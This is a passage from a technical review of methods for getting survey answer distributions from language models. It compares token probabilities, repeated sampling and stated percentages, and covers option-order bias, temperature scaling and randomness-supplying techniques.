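A researcher can avoid the choice by adding up the probabilities of all tokens that stand for the same option. Ahnert, Haensch and colleagues (2025) do this in *Survey Response Generation*, which compares eight ways to get survey answers from a model. In a question about the 2016 US election, they count "Don", "donald" and "Tru" as the start of an answer for Donald Trump.

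Answers written out in full cause a different problem. "A great deal" and "A fair amount" both begin with "A", so the first token can't distinguish them. The researcher then has to compute the probability of each complete answer $a$, made up of the tokens $a_1$ to $a_m$, by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens:

$$P(a\mid c)=\prod_{k=1}^{m}p(a_k\mid c,a_1,\dots,a_{k-1})$$

The results are then rescaled across the options as before. They depend on the wording of the options, because some of the probability for strong government action may go to "A lot", which isn't on the list. Letters avoid this problem, but the model has to match each letter to the right text. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues suggest that small models may be unable to do this reliably.

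### Access to the probabilities

Anyone who can download a model can read the probability of every token, but commercial interfaces usually return fewer probabilities. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues could see only the five most probable tokens of OpenAI's models, and in 2025 Ahnert and colleagues put the limit at 20.

Answer options can therefore be missing. Suppose the five visible tokens are A (0.90), B (0.04), "I" (0.02), "The" (0.015) and C (0.01). They sum to 0.985, leaving 0.015 for all other tokens, including D. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues follow Santurkar and colleagues in giving a missing option the lower of the remaining probability and the smallest visible one. D therefore gets 0.01, the highest value it could have, though its true value may be close to zero. The difference hardly affects TV, but it can change the KL divergence.

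Ahnert and colleagues also tested a second approach, which restricts the model's vocabulary to the answer options. This ensures that no option is missing, but it also makes every reply look valid, even if the model would otherwise have refused.

Some providers return no token probabilities. Meister and colleagues, for example, report them for OpenAI's models and Llama 3 but not for the two Anthropic models in their study. The ten models that Ahnert and colleagues tested and the 15 in *Mind the Gap* all have downloadable weights. The results below are therefore much better evidence about open models than about the strongest commercial ones.

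When an interface does return probabilities, they may change between identical calls. *Implicit and Explicit Research Quality Score Probabilities from ChatGPT* (2025) gives an example in which ChatGPT rated the same research article several times. It gave a score of 3 a probability of 90 percent and a score of 4 a probability of 10 percent on one run, then 82 and 18 percent on the next. A single reading from a commercial model is therefore not always exact, and averaging several calls is safer.

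### When the result equals repeated sampling

Token probabilities equal the answer frequencies from an unlimited number of repeated calls if the answer is a single token, the model writes nothing before it, and the temperature is 1 with no cut-off for unlikely tokens. Under these conditions, a model that gives options A, B, C and D probabilities of 94%, 4%, 1% and 1% would return A in about 9,400 of 10,000 calls. Reading the probabilities gives the distribution without making those calls.

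Many replies don't begin with the answer. The model may start with "Sure" or a sentence about how complex the issue is. If $r$ stands for whatever text comes before the answer, including no text at all, the probability that the model finally chooses option $i$ is

$$P(i)=\sum_r P(r)\,P(i\mid r)$$

The first-token reading covers only the case in which $r$ is empty. Suppose the model starts its answer with a letter 60 percent of the time, choosing among the four options with probabilities 94/4/1/1. The other 40 percent of the time, it writes an introduction first and then chooses with probabilities 50/30/15/5. Its written answers will split about 76/14/7/3, but the first-token reading will still be 94/4/1/1.

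Reasoning models are an extreme case because they normally write a long text before answering. Ahnert and colleagues therefore read the probabilities at the first token after the reasoning. This gives $P(i\mid r)$ for one piece of reasoning $r$. If that reasoning ends in favour of B, the probability of B may be close to 100 percent even if another run would have ended in favour of C. To estimate $P(i)$, a researcher has to generate many pieces of reasoning and average the readings, which brings back the computation and sampling error of repeated sampling.

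*Representational Equality in Cross-country Value Simulation* (2026) finds that token probabilities closely track the counts from repeated generation on multiple-choice questions from the World Values Survey. For surveys with fixed options, it therefore recommends token probabilities as a substitute that needs less computation than repeated generation. This result supports token probabilities only as an estimate of the model's sampled answers, since both distributions can be equally far from the public's.

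### Concentration on one or two options

The best-known problem with token probabilities is that instruction-tuned models put nearly all the probability on one or two options, even when people are divided. Durmus and colleagues found this in 2023. Meister and colleagues confirmed it in 2024 for GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 3 70B, whose token probabilities were further from the human answers than equal probabilities for every option would have been. The same thing happened when the prompt gave the exact odds of a biased coin.

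Newer models show the same pattern. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (July 2026) reports that a model given the same persona and question repeatedly returned the same answer every time on more than half of the items. The model's internal probabilities were also concentrated on a single option, so the lack of variety was already present before sampling.

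*Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration* (2026) finds similar concentration outside surveys. On maths problems, the instruction-tuned Gemma4-31B-it gave its preferred first token an average probability of 0.995, while the base model's probabilities were more spread out. When the tuned model was forced to begin with one of its less likely tokens, it solved the problems almost as often, so its strong preference for one opening was a poor guide to how good the alternatives were. The comparison is only suggestive, because in a survey the first token is the answer itself, but it is a reason not to interpret 94 percent as a measure of how strongly the model favours A.

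### Dependence on option order and labels

A model may also choose A because it comes first or because of the letter itself. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues tested this on 43 models, from 110 million to 175 billion parameters, with 25 questions from the US Census Bureau's American Community Survey about facts such as sex, health insurance and employment. For each question they varied which answer had which letter, using every possible order if there were at most six options and up to 5,000 orders otherwise. For OpenAI's models they used at most 50 orders because of the cost.

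They then averaged the results in two ways. Averaging by letter shows whether the model prefers a label. With $\bar{O}$ as the average distribution over letters and $k$ as the number of options, they define

$$\text{A-bias}=P(\bar{O}=\text{A})-\frac{1}{k}$$

A model that responds only to the content of the options has an A-bias of zero, because each option is labelled A equally often. If a model gave the letter A a probability of 94 percent whichever option it labelled, its A-bias on the income question would be $0.94-0.25=0.69$. All 43 models had substantial A-bias, which was strongest in models with a few billion parameters or fewer, and instruction tuning did not remove it.

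Averaging each option's probability over the different orderings gives the *adjusted* distribution, in which the effects of letters and positions cancel out. Base models' adjusted distributions were almost uniform on every question. For example, most people answer no when asked whether they gave birth in the past year, but these models' adjusted answers were split almost evenly. Tuned models' adjusted distributions varied more from question to question but were not consistently closer to the census. GPT-4 matched the census best, but its adjusted answers were closer to the census than to a uniform distribution on only 6 of the 25 questions.

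A model can have near-uniform adjusted answers even if it strongly favors one option in every call. The model that always gives 94 percent to the letter A has an adjusted distribution of 25/25/25/25 on the income question. Its TV from the public falls from 0.54 to 0.20, although the model has no information about public opinion.

The number of answer orders also matters. Researchers often reverse an ordered scale instead of shuffling it, because a shuffled list such as "a great deal, nothing at all, a fair amount, not much" would read oddly. If the same model answers once in each order, the averages are 47.5 percent for "a great deal", 47.5 percent for "nothing at all" and 2.5 percent for each middle option. The public would then appear split into two extreme camps only because of the model's bias toward the letter A.

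These biases affect conclusions about whose opinions a model reflects, since a model that spreads probability almost evenly across the answers best matches groups whose opinions are evenly divided. Santurkar and colleagues found that base models were most aligned with people who had lower incomes, were politically moderate, or were Protestant or Catholic. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues point out that these groups' answers are the most evenly divided in the same surveys. The answers of people over 65 and widowed people, whom the models matched poorly, are the least evenly divided in these surveys. They found the same relationship between alignment and evenness in the questions of GlobalOpinionQA. On the US opinion surveys, Llama 2 70B Chat and two Llama 3 Instruct models did not follow this pattern before adjustment.

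Ahnert and colleagues ran a more recent test on ten models from the Llama 3, OLMo 2 and Qwen 3 families. They asked simulated people about vote choice and social change in four versions, with the answer options as letters or full text and in original or reversed order. They then measured how well each simulated person's answers agreed across the versions, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

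| Method | 1–3 billion parameters | 7–8 billion | 32–70 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-token probabilities | 0.34 | 0.23 | 0.27 |
| First token, restricted vocabulary | 0.07 | 0.15 | 0.53 |
| First token after "My answer is" | 0.11 | 0.24 | 0.32 |
| Model writes one valid option | 0.18 | 0.49 | 0.74 |

Larger models were much more consistent when they wrote an answer, but their ordinary first-token readings were no more consistent than those of smaller models. So the sensitivity to order and labels is not just a weakness of 2023 models. These figures compare only the top answers, so they don't measure how far the whole distributions moved.

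### Mismatch with the written answer

Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *My Answer is C*, tested whether the letter with the highest first-token probability matches the answer the model then writes. They gave six instruction-tuned models from the Llama 2 and Mistral families 414 questions about public issues from OpinionQA, each with the options in ten different orders. They classified the written answers with a model trained on hand-labelled replies, which was right 99 percent of the time.

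The answer with the most probable label differed from the answer in the model's written reply in up to 66.2 percent of cases for Llama 2 7B and 13.3 percent for Llama 2 70B. Wang and colleagues had the models always write their most probable token, so a model would have begun its reply with C if C had been its most probable token. A mismatch therefore generally means that the reply began with something other than a label, and that the method compared the probabilities of letters the model was not about to write.

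Refusals explain many of the mismatches. Llama 2 7B declined to answer in as many as 51.4 percent of cases, often in its own words rather than by choosing the "Refused" option. Santurkar and colleagues had reported low refusal rates using token probabilities, which can't detect a refusal that begins with "I". But a considerable share of the mismatches didn't involve refusals.

Telling the model to start with a single letter reduced the mismatch in five of the six models, but showing an example that ended in "Answer: C" mostly made it worse. With this example, C was Llama 2 70B's most likely first token about 85 percent of the time, compared with 32 percent under the single-letter instruction, while its written answers were more evenly spread. The model had apparently copied the letter from the example, so a format example can bias the measured opinions.

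In five of the six models, written answers also changed less when the options were reordered. Some of this stability may come from refusals, which don't depend on the order. *Look at the Text* (2024) ran further tests with altered prompts and also found written answers more robust, except in a Mistral model whose first token and written answer already matched.

Starting the model's reply with "My answer is" should reduce the mismatch, because a label is then the natural next token. Ahnert and colleagues found that this helped on only some surveys. Compared with the ordinary first-token reading, it lowered the TV from real voters by 0.12 for the 2017 German election and by 0.20 for the 2025 one. It made no significant difference for the 2016 US election or for questions about social change. They advise against using token probabilities to simulate survey answers, at least with instruction-tuned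 models.

### Flattening the probabilities with temperature

If the main error is that the probabilities are too concentrated, a researcher can flatten them after reading them. *Temperature scaling* raises each share to the power $1/T$ and rescales:

$$q_i(T)=\frac{q_i^{1/T}}{\sum_j q_j^{1/T}}$$

The table applies this to the token probabilities in the income example and compares the result with the public's 40/30/20/10.

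| Temperature | A | B | C | D | TV from the public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 0.54 |
| 2 | 71 | 15 | 7 | 7 | 0.31 |
| 4 | 48 | 22 | 15 | 15 | 0.13 |
| 10 | 33 | 24 | 21 | 21 | 0.12 |
| No limit | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 0.20 |

The lowest TV is about 0.08, at a temperature just below $T=6$. Some error always remains because temperature can't reorder the options or break the tie between C and D. If the public's top answer had been B, no temperature would have made it the model's top answer too. Scaling also makes A-bias, the preference for the letter itself, less visible without correcting it.

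Finding the best temperature requires the human answers. Meister and colleagues chose a separate temperature for each dataset and steering method by minimizing the TV from the true survey results. A researcher simulating a new survey would not have those results, so the scores show only what scaling could achieve with them. Scaling reduced average TV from 0.550 to 0.273 for GPT-4 and from 0.455 to 0.296 for GPT-3.5, which moved both models from worse than the uniform baseline of 0.363 to better than it.

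For Llama 3 70B, TV fell only from 0.495 to 0.469, and on GlobalOpinionQA it rose from 0.455 to 0.491. These results are odd because leaving the temperature at 1 would have kept the original score, and a very high temperature should have brought the average close to the uniform baseline. They may be partly due to how the temperature was chosen, or to options with a recorded probability of zero, which no temperature can raise.

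A temperature that works on one set of questions may fail on another because the model's probabilities can be equally concentrated whether people agree or not. Suppose the model gives the same 94/4/1/1 on a question where the public does divide that way. The temperature of 4 that reduced the error on the income question to 0.13 would raise the error on this one from 0 to 0.46. A single temperature is a compromise between the two, and the best value depends on how many questions in the survey have a near-consensus and how concentrated the model's probabilities are. The temperature therefore has to be fitted again for each new version of the model.

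## Asking many times and counting the answers

Repeated sampling avoids several problems with token probabilities. Researchers can use it on commercial models that don't return probabilities, and they can count refusals and answers that come after introductory text. But it can't produce more variety than the model's probabilities contain.

Several studies have put the correct shares in the prompt and tested how well the model's sampled answers match them. A failure then can't be due to a lack of information about the public. Models usually fail these tests when each call returns one answer, and they do much better when one call returns a list of answers.

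### Three ways to collect the answers

The simplest method is to send the same prompt many times and count the answers. The calls share no memory, so at any temperature above 0 the answers are independent draws from one distribution. As the number of calls grows, the share of each answer approaches its probability under the model, which may differ from its share among the public. Each answer takes a separate call, so 100 answers to each of 100 questions take 10,000 calls.

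Survey simulations more often make one call per persona and pool the answers, which costs the same number of calls. The calls are still independent, but each persona has its own distribution. If $P(i\mid k)$ is the probability that the model answers $i$ as persona $k$, the expected pooled share over $n$ personas is

$$q_i=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}P(i\mid k)$$

The distribution of counted answers matches the population's if the personas have the same mix of traits as the population and each call returns a random draw from the answers that people with those traits would give.

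The random draw matters because people with the same traits disagree. Suppose a population consists of two equal groups, with 60 percent of one and 55 percent of the other in favour of a policy. Overall support is then 57.5 percent, but if a model gives every persona its group's majority answer, the result is 100 percent. If support is instead 60 percent in one group and 40 percent in the other, the same method gives the correct overall figure of 50 percent, but the gap between the groups is 100 points instead of 20.

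GPT-4o comes close to this extreme. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, it gave the same answer more than 90 percent of the time for 80 of 100 combinations of persona and question. Matching the personas to each question didn't help. The average TV was 0.484 with personas drawn from the people who had answered that question and 0.459 with one general set, a difference that could be due to chance.

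Requesting all the answers to a question in one sequence takes far fewer calls than sampling them separately, since 100 questions need only 100 calls. Meister and colleagues asked for 30 answers as a string of letters such as ABBBA, a format that smaller models struggled to follow. The answers in a sequence are not independent, because the model reads its earlier answers before adding the next one. Thirty answers in one sequence therefore don't provide the same evidence as 30 separate calls, and measuring how stable the shares are requires comparing several sequences. The length of the sequence also limits precision, since with 30 answers the shares can only change in steps of 3.3 percentage points.

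### Tests with the target stated in the prompt

In Meister and colleagues' biased-coin test, GPT-4's token probabilities did not match the odds stated in the prompt, but its sequence of 30 flips and its written percentages both came much closer. Since the prompt gave the odds, the difference must come from how the model was asked to express them.

*Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* runs a larger version of this test. GPT-4o received a target distribution and returned one answer per call, with 200 calls per target at temperature 1.

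| Target stated in the prompt | Share of calls with the most common answer | TV from the target |
|---|---|---|
| 100 percent on one option | 100 | 0.00 |
| 70/30 | 100 | 0.30 |
| 50/30/20 | 98 | 0.48 |
| 50/0/0/0/50 | 100 | 0.50 |
| 40/30/15/10/5 | 100 | 0.60 |
| 20/20/20/20/20 | 94 | 0.74 |

With the 70/30 target, the model answered A every time. With the 30/70 target, it answered B every time, so the instruction did affect the output. With the 50/0/0/0/50 target, it never chose the three options with a share of zero, but it always chose the same one of the two that should have appeared equally often. It seems to use the stated shares to identify a correct answer, as it would with an ordinary question.

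The failure also occurs when there is no list of shares to misread. When asked for a random whole number from 1 to 100, GPT-4o gave 42 in 78 percent of calls, Gemini 3 Flash gave 42 in 91 percent, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave 47 every time. When the prompt ruled out 42, GPT-4o gave 37 in 52 percent of calls. It gave 7 in 97 percent of calls when asked for a number from 1 to 10, and heads in 85 percent when asked to flip a coin.

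GPT-5.4 did much better. Its most common answer, 73, made up only 11 percent of its answers, and it used 59 different numbers in 200 calls, where a perfect sampler would use about 87. It also answered A in 77 percent of calls when the target was 70/30. But when the target was five equally likely numbers, it still gave one of them 46 percent of the time, and its average TV over five targets was 0.29, which is too high for a random-number generator. Newer models may have less of this problem, though one model is weak evidence for a trend.

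*Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players* (Zhao, Du and Wang, 2026) tested 11 models on 15 standard distributions, from a coin with a 70 percent chance of one outcome to heavy-tailed curves. Each model produced 1,000 numbers in separate calls and another 1,000 in a single reply, and a significance test checked whether each set of numbers fitted the target distribution. With separate calls, ten models failed on all 15 distributions and the other passed on one. With a single reply, the best model passed on 40 percent of the distributions, and the median pass rate was 7 percent.

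These pass rates understate how well lists work for surveys. With 1,000 flips, a model fails the coin test if it is off by about four points, which would be an excellent result in an opinion simulation. The distances from the target are more informative. On the coin, eight of the 11 models were between 0.27 and 0.32 away when they answered in separate calls, about as far as a model that always gives the more likely outcome. In the lists, no model was more than 0.16 away.

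Zhao and colleagues also tested personas that models invent themselves. Six models each wrote 1,000 descriptions of a person, one per call, from a prompt that included US census shares for ethnicity. GPT-4o described no Hispanic people, although the target was 20 percent, and 33.5 percent of the people it described were Asian, against a target of 6.5 percent. Drawing personas from survey records avoids this error.

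Reasoning before the answer doesn't solve the problem either. *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs* (Gu, De and colleagues, 2026) tested models from the Gemini and Qwen3 families, which often described the distribution correctly and then gave a biased sample. In one test, the model guarded four servers and had to inspect each equally often so that an attacker couldn't predict its choice. Over 1,024 calls, Gemini 3.1 Pro inspected server C 70 percent of the time and servers A and D together only 0.3 percent. An attacker who noticed this pattern would succeed in 99.9 percent of attempts, compared with 75 percent against a random guard.

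### How high the temperature would have to be

The obvious remedy is a higher temperature. The formula for next-token probabilities shows how high it would have to be. Dividing the probability of A by that of B cancels the sum in the denominator and leaves

$$\frac{p_A}{p_B}=e^{(z_A-z_B)/T}$$

The difference between the scores, $z_A-z_B$, is the *logit gap*. Its unit is the nat, which belongs to natural logarithms as the bit belongs to base 2. If the gap is 14 nats, A is $e^{14}$, or about 1.2 million, times as likely as B at temperature 1. For a 70/30 split the ratio has to be $0.7/0.3$, whose natural logarithm is 0.847. The temperature must therefore be

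$$T=\frac{14}{\ln(0.7/0.3)}=\frac{14}{0.847}\approx 16.5$$

*Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* reports a gap of 14.75 nats for GPT-4o on the 70/30 target. Producing that split would require a temperature of about 17, but OpenAI's interface allows at most 2. At 2, a model with a 14-nat gap would answer B about once in 1,100 calls.

Each target would also need its own temperature. For 50/30/20, the gap between the top two options was 3.75 nats, which would require a temperature of about 7. For 40/30/15/10/5, the gap was more than 16 nats, which would require a temperature of at least 56.

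Oddly, telling the model that A should appear 70 percent of the time raised the gap between A and B to 14.75 nats, from 6.5 without any instruction about shares. This fits the idea that the model uses the stated shares to find the one correct answer.

Even if an interface allowed a temperature of 17, the replies would be useless, because temperature flattens the distribution over the whole vocabulary, not just the answer options. Suppose 100,000 other tokens each have a score 40 nats below A's. They practically never appear at temperature 1, but at temperature 17 each has about a tenth of A's probability, so together they outweigh A by more than 9,000 to 1. A researcher could exclude them by restricting the vocabulary to A and B, but would still need to know the right temperature in advance. When Gu and colleagues raised the temperature as high as 10, the samples still failed their tests,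 and many replies no longer had the required format.

### Recognizing coin flips and producing them

A model that fails to produce a distribution can still recognize it in data. In *Flipping Against All Odds*, Xiao, Zenn and colleagues (2025) simulated 100 coin flips with a computer program for each of 11 probabilities between 0 and 1. They paired each set of flips with each of the 11 probabilities and asked Llama 3.1 70B whether the flips came from a coin with that probability. The model was good at rejecting wrong probabilities, but it sometimes rejected the right one too, because 100 flips seldom match the coin's probability exactly.

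The researchers then had the same model produce the flips, one per call, and judged them by the same method. This time the flips often didn't match the requested probability, except at 0 and 1, where no randomness is needed. When they didn't match, there were usually too many ones.

Part of this bias comes from the wording of the prompt, which mentioned only the probability of a 1. Over 101 target probabilities, Llama's average total variation distance (TV) was 0.25 with this wording and 0.12 with a prompt that stated the probabilities of both outcomes. Other models did best with other wordings, so no single prompt is best for all of them. Longer reasoning helped Llama slightly and sometimes made other models worse.

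The comparison is limited because training that rewards good individual replies gives a model much more practice at recognizing a coin from 100 flips than at producing flips. Recognizing the coin is a matter of counting, and each question has a correct answer. When the model produces the flips, an error can be seen only across a large number of them.

### Why a list comes closer to the target

When a model gives many answers in a single reply, the earlier answers are part of the input for the next one, so the model can correct an excess of A by writing B. Even a model that always picks its most probable token, and would return A in every separate call, could match a 70/30 target exactly by writing seven As and then three Bs.

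*Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* compared ten prompts. Eight asked GPT-4o for one answer per call. One of these was a plain request, and others told the model how biased its earlier answers had been, named the bias, or gave 20 examples in the right proportions. Averaged over five target distributions, the total variation distance (TV) for these eight prompts was between 0.43 and 0.52. The other two prompts asked for either a list of 20 answers or written percentages, which a program then sampled from. Both had an average TV of 0.03. A perfect sampler would average about 0.04 with 200 draws, so neither method had measurable error beyond sampling noise.

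The most elaborate of the eight prompts told the model to think of a random number between 0 and 1 and use it to choose the answer, but this failed. For the 70/30 target, the rule was to answer A for any number up to 0.7 and B for anything higher. The model applied this rule correctly in all 200 calls, but its numbers ran only from 0.23 to 0.65, so it always answered A. For some targets with five options, most of the model's answers didn't follow from the numbers it had written down.

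Changing the length of the list confirms that the match depends on the earlier answers in it. When the prompt asked for a "list" of one coin flip, the TV was 0.45. With two flips it fell to 0, because each list had one head and one tail. If the flips had been independent, many of the 40 lists would have had two heads or two tails. The lists estimate the shares well but imitate random draws poorly, since lists of 20 also had nearly the same order every time and the coin lists tended to alternate between heads and tails.

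Gu and colleagues created a similar effect in separate calls by adding all the previous answers to each new prompt. Gemini 2.5 Pro then chose the digits 0 to 9 roughly equally often, although it tended to avoid digits near its last choice. When the prompt contained only the last answer, the model mostly alternated between 7 and either 1 or 2. The history has to be long enough to show which answers are missing. The method is slow because each call can't start until the previous one finishes.

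The model gives the first answer in a list with no earlier answers to take into account. When Gu and colleagues requested many lists, the first values were as biased as one would expect from separate calls. A researcher who keeps only the first answer from each list therefore loses the benefit of requesting lists.

Long lists have their own problems. Zhao and colleagues describe the error in a list of $N$ answers as the result of two opposing effects:

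$$\mathcal{E}(N)=\mathcal{E}(N_0)-\mathrm{Corr}(N)+\mathrm{Drift}(N)$$

Here $\mathcal{E}(N_0)$ is the error in the shortest list tested, $\mathrm{Corr}(N)$ is the largest improvement on it at any length up to $N$, and $\mathrm{Drift}(N)$ is how far the error has risen again since its lowest point. These terms describe the measurements and don't explain what happens inside the model. For DeepSeek-V3.2 and Kimi-K2, errors fell at first and then rose steadily in lists of more than 1,000 numbers. Gu and colleagues also found lists with the wrong number of answers and lists that kept repeating the same ten values. Opinion studies usually ask for far fewer answers, so a list of 20 or 30 mostly avoids the drift.

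A list still can't replace personas when a study needs individual respondents. The model generates each answer partly to balance the earlier ones, so no answer represents a particular respondent, and a researcher can't relate it to an age, a party or an answer to another question.

### Varying the prompt between calls

*Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* proposes *Prompt-Perturbed Argyle* (PPA) for studies that need one answer per persona. The name refers to a 2023 study by Argyle and colleagues that introduced the method of pooling personas. Each PPA call randomly combines one of four option orders, one of three phrasings of the question and one of three positions for the persona text, giving 36 possible versions of the prompt. Each persona still answers once, so the number of calls stays the same.

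PPA reduced GPT-4o's average TV from 0.46 to 0.36 on 100 OpinionQA questions. On a subset of 13 questions, varying only the order of the options gave 60 percent of the improvement, varying only the phrasing gave 56 percent, and varying both gave almost all of it. Random changes to spacing, punctuation and opening words gave 13 percent, and raising the temperature to 1.5 gave about 15 percent.

PPA relies on the same sensitivity to option order that Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues identified as a bias. This is a reason to be suspicious of its results, because shuffling the options can push answers towards equal shares, and almost any extra spread reduces the TV of a model that always gives the same answer. The study includes two checks that address this concern. With PPA, the pooled answers of the open model Qwen3-8B were closer to the percentages the same model stated for the population (a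 TV of 0.29) than to equal shares (0.36). Across 25 questions, the difference between GPT-4o's Democratic and Republican personas also followed the real difference more closely with PPA (a correlation of 0.68, up from 0.57).

So the added variety contains some information about people, but it still comes from the wording. If a persona would have answered differently with the options reversed, its answer reflects the random choice of prompt as much as the persona. PPA also doesn't always help. On eight two-option questions, it raised Qwen2.5-7B's TV from 0.150 to 0.222.

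### Supplying or constructing randomness

*Verbalized rejection sampling*, which Xiao and colleagues propose, adapts a standard statistical method. A computer program flips a fair coin and shows the result to the model, which decides whether to accept or reject it. Rejected flips are discarded and the program tries again. In general, if $P$ is the target and $Q$ the distribution of the proposals, the model should accept proposal $x$ with probability

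$$A(x)=\frac{P(x)}{M\,Q(x)}$$

where $M$ is the largest value of $P(x)/Q(x)$. For a 70/30 target and a fair coin, $M=0.7/0.5=1.4$. The model should therefore accept A every time and B with probability $0.3/(1.4\times0.5)$, or about 43 percent. For every 100 As and 100 Bs proposed, it keeps 100 As and 43 Bs, which is 70/30. Each accepted answer takes 1.4 calls on average.

For Llama 3.1 70B, this reduced the average TV over the 101 coins from 0.20 to 0.06. With 100 flips per coin, a perfect sampler would average about 0.03. Xiao and colleagues also report large improvements for GPT-4.1 nano, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen2.5 72B.

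The improvement is surprising because accepting B 43 percent of the time is itself a biased coin flip. Part of the explanation is that the program supplies most of the randomness, so the model only needs to be random about B. Errors in that decision also shrink. If the model accepts B 55 percent of the time instead of 43, B's final share is $0.55/1.55$, or 35 percent, so an error of 12 points becomes one of about 5. The wording of the prompt also helps, for less clear reasons. The model often calculated the acceptance probability incorrectly, but instructions to calculate it correctly raised the average TV from 0.06 to 0.07.

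*String Seed of Thought* (Misaki and Akiba, 2025) prompts the model to write a random-looking string and then calculate its answer from that string. For example, the model could add up the character codes, take the last digit of the sum, and answer A for 0 to 6 and B for 7 to 9. Misaki and Akiba report that this makes models nearly as accurate as a pseudo-random number generator, the kind of program computers normally use for random numbers.

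This is compatible with the finding of Gu and colleagues that models asked to invent a starting number for such a generator kept favouring the same numbers. A long string has an advantage over a single number because small amounts of randomness in its characters add up. If each character's code is even 80 percent of the time, one character gives an 80/20 coin, but the sum of ten independent codes is even 50.3 percent of the time. The characters a model writes are not fully independent, so the real gain is smaller. At temperature 0 there would be no gain, since every call would produce the same string.

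The prompt can also contain a random number. Gu and colleagues had a program generate a number between 0 and 1, then asked models to use it to choose among equally likely options. Qwen3 models with 4 billion parameters or more passed the test for ten options. Letting the model write and run code to generate the number was less reliable than one might expect. The code usually didn't set a starting value for the random number generator, and the environment that ran it used the same one each time. Separate calls therefore returned identical numbers until the prompt told the model to use the current time.

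Verbalized rejection sampling, random strings and supplied random numbers all require a target distribution, which in an opinion study is what the researcher wants to find out. The model would first have to state how a persona's answers divide, say 70/30, and then draw from those percentages. Ordinary software can make that draw without bias, and Meister and colleagues recommend this for models that state distributions much better than they sample from them. The accuracy of the simulated answers then depends on how accurate the stated percentages are.

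## Asking the model to state percentages

Stated percentages avoid the concentration on one answer that affects the other two methods, because a single reply can describe a divided public. A model that would answer A to the income question in every call can still reply 35/30/20/15 when asked for percentages.

The model gives its percentages as text, so a program has to extract them and sometimes repair them. They need not match how often the model would choose each option if it answered the question itself.

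### The request

Meister and colleagues built their prompt from the survey question with its lettered options, an optional instruction to simulate an answer from a group such as Democrats, and an instruction to reply with percentages in JSON. JSON is a text format that pairs each label with a value, as in {A: 25%, B: 20%, C: 45%, D: 10%}. To request one answer instead, a researcher can replace only the last instruction with one to reply with a single letter.

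This makes the methods easy to compare, but the wording is ambiguous because "an answer" means a single answer, while the reply has to be a distribution. Meister and colleagues gave clearer instructions to the people who did the same task for comparison, asking them to estimate how Democrats would respond and showing them an example in which 30 percent own a gun and 70 percent don't.

*Tutorial 2* in the documentation of QSTN, a software package for surveying language models, gives a complete prompt. The prompt tells the model that it is an expert political analyst and asks it to predict the 2024 US presidential election. The model must reply only in JSON, with five candidates' names as labels and vote percentages that add up to 100.

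For an opinion survey, the prompt should match how the researcher computed the reference distribution. If the human percentages exclude refusals, the prompt should ask only about people who gave an answer. It should also name the population and the year, or the model may describe a different public from the one surveyed.

### From text to shares

Small and older models often fail to produce the requested format. In tests by Meister and colleagues, Llama 2 70B followed the instructions for percentages 97 percent of the time, Llama 2 7B 52 percent and Llama 3 8B 40 percent. Two small coding models almost never followed them. When asked for the 30-letter sequence instead, Llama 2 70B produced it only 3 percent of the time.

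Because only some interfaces can force a model to return valid JSON, *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions*, which asked models where travellers would fly, accepted free text from all of them. A program converted airport names to standard codes where it could and discarded the rest. If an opinion study discards invalid replies and the model tends to refuse contentious questions, an average over the remaining replies will mostly describe the easier questions.

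The numbers may also fail to add up to 100. Researchers usually divide each one by the total, as with token probabilities. If the model writes 40/30/20/20, which adds up to 110, rescaling gives about 36/27/18/18. But if the 20 for D was simply a mistake for 10, rescaling spreads the error over all four options, and the result has a TV of 0.08 from the intended 40/30/20/10. A total of 99 or 101 is harmless, since real survey percentages can also miss 100 by a point. One example that Meister and colleagues showed their human participants has shares of 69, 17, 13 and 0, which add up to 99. A total of 130 suggests that the model didn't treat the options as shares of one whole, and it is safer to ask again.

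Because repeated replies can differ, a researcher may average $R$ of them:

$$\bar q_i=\frac{1}{R}\sum_{r=1}^{R}q_i^{(r)}$$

The TV between this average and the human shares can't exceed the average TV of the separate replies, because errors in opposite directions cancel. Averaging doesn't remove an error that every reply shares. The average may also be a distribution the model never stated. If half the replies are 60/20/10/10 and half are 20/60/10/10, the average is 40/40/10/10, which hides the conflict between the two answers. How much the replies differ is therefore worth reporting along with their average.

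### Cost and coverage

Asking a model to state percentages can take far fewer calls than repeated sampling. *Evidence-based Distributional Alignment for Large Language Models* (Pham, Qu and colleagues, 2026) compared several methods on 2,403 survey questions. Repeated sampling used 10,000 answers per question, or about 24 million for each model. Stated percentages need one reply per question, and their average error was about the same as that of repeated sampling.

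The advantage of stated percentages grows with the number of options. Even with a perfect sampler, an option with a true share of 0.1 percent would need about 3,000 separate answers to have a 95 percent chance of appearing at least once. *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* used stated distributions for 300 possible destination airports because token probabilities and repeated single choices were impractical at that scale.

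Even so, one reply covered only a small part of the list. For a given departure airport, Llama 3.3 70B gave 15 to 19 destinations a share above zero in one reply, and 32 to 43 across 20 replies. Few new destinations appeared after the first three to six replies. For flights from Indianapolis, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model named 29 destinations in one reply and 100 across 20 replies, and new ones kept appearing until about the seventeenth reply.

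Better coverage does not guarantee better estimates, because the small model's 100 destinations may include many that few travellers would choose. The study tests whether a model's replies are reproducible and does not compare them with real travel.

### Origin in research on stated confidence

The idea of asking a model for numbers comes from research on how well models judge their own answers. In *Just Ask for Calibration*, Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) asked models tuned with human feedback to state the probability that an answer was correct. They found that these stated probabilities can be better calibrated than token probabilities. Meister and colleagues cite this result as a reason to try asking for percentages when measuring opinions.

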